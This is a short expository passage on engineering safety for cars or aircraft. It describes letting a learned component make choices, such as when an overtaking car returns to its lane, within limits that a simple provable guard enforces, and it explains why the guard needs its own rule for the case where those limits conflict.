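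For a car or an aircraft, engineers can combine the two approaches by letting a learned component use its judgment within limits that a simple guard enforces. The overtaking car could choose when to return, as long as it always left a gap of at least 10 metres and never stayed out when an oncoming vehicle was less than a set number of seconds away. Engineers could prove that the guard enforces those limits, provided that it measures distance and speed accurately enough. The limits would conflict when the oncoming vehicle and the car behind are both too close, and the guard would then need a rule about whom to endanger. It can't rely on the learned component's judgment for that rule, because the guard has to work when that judgment fails.
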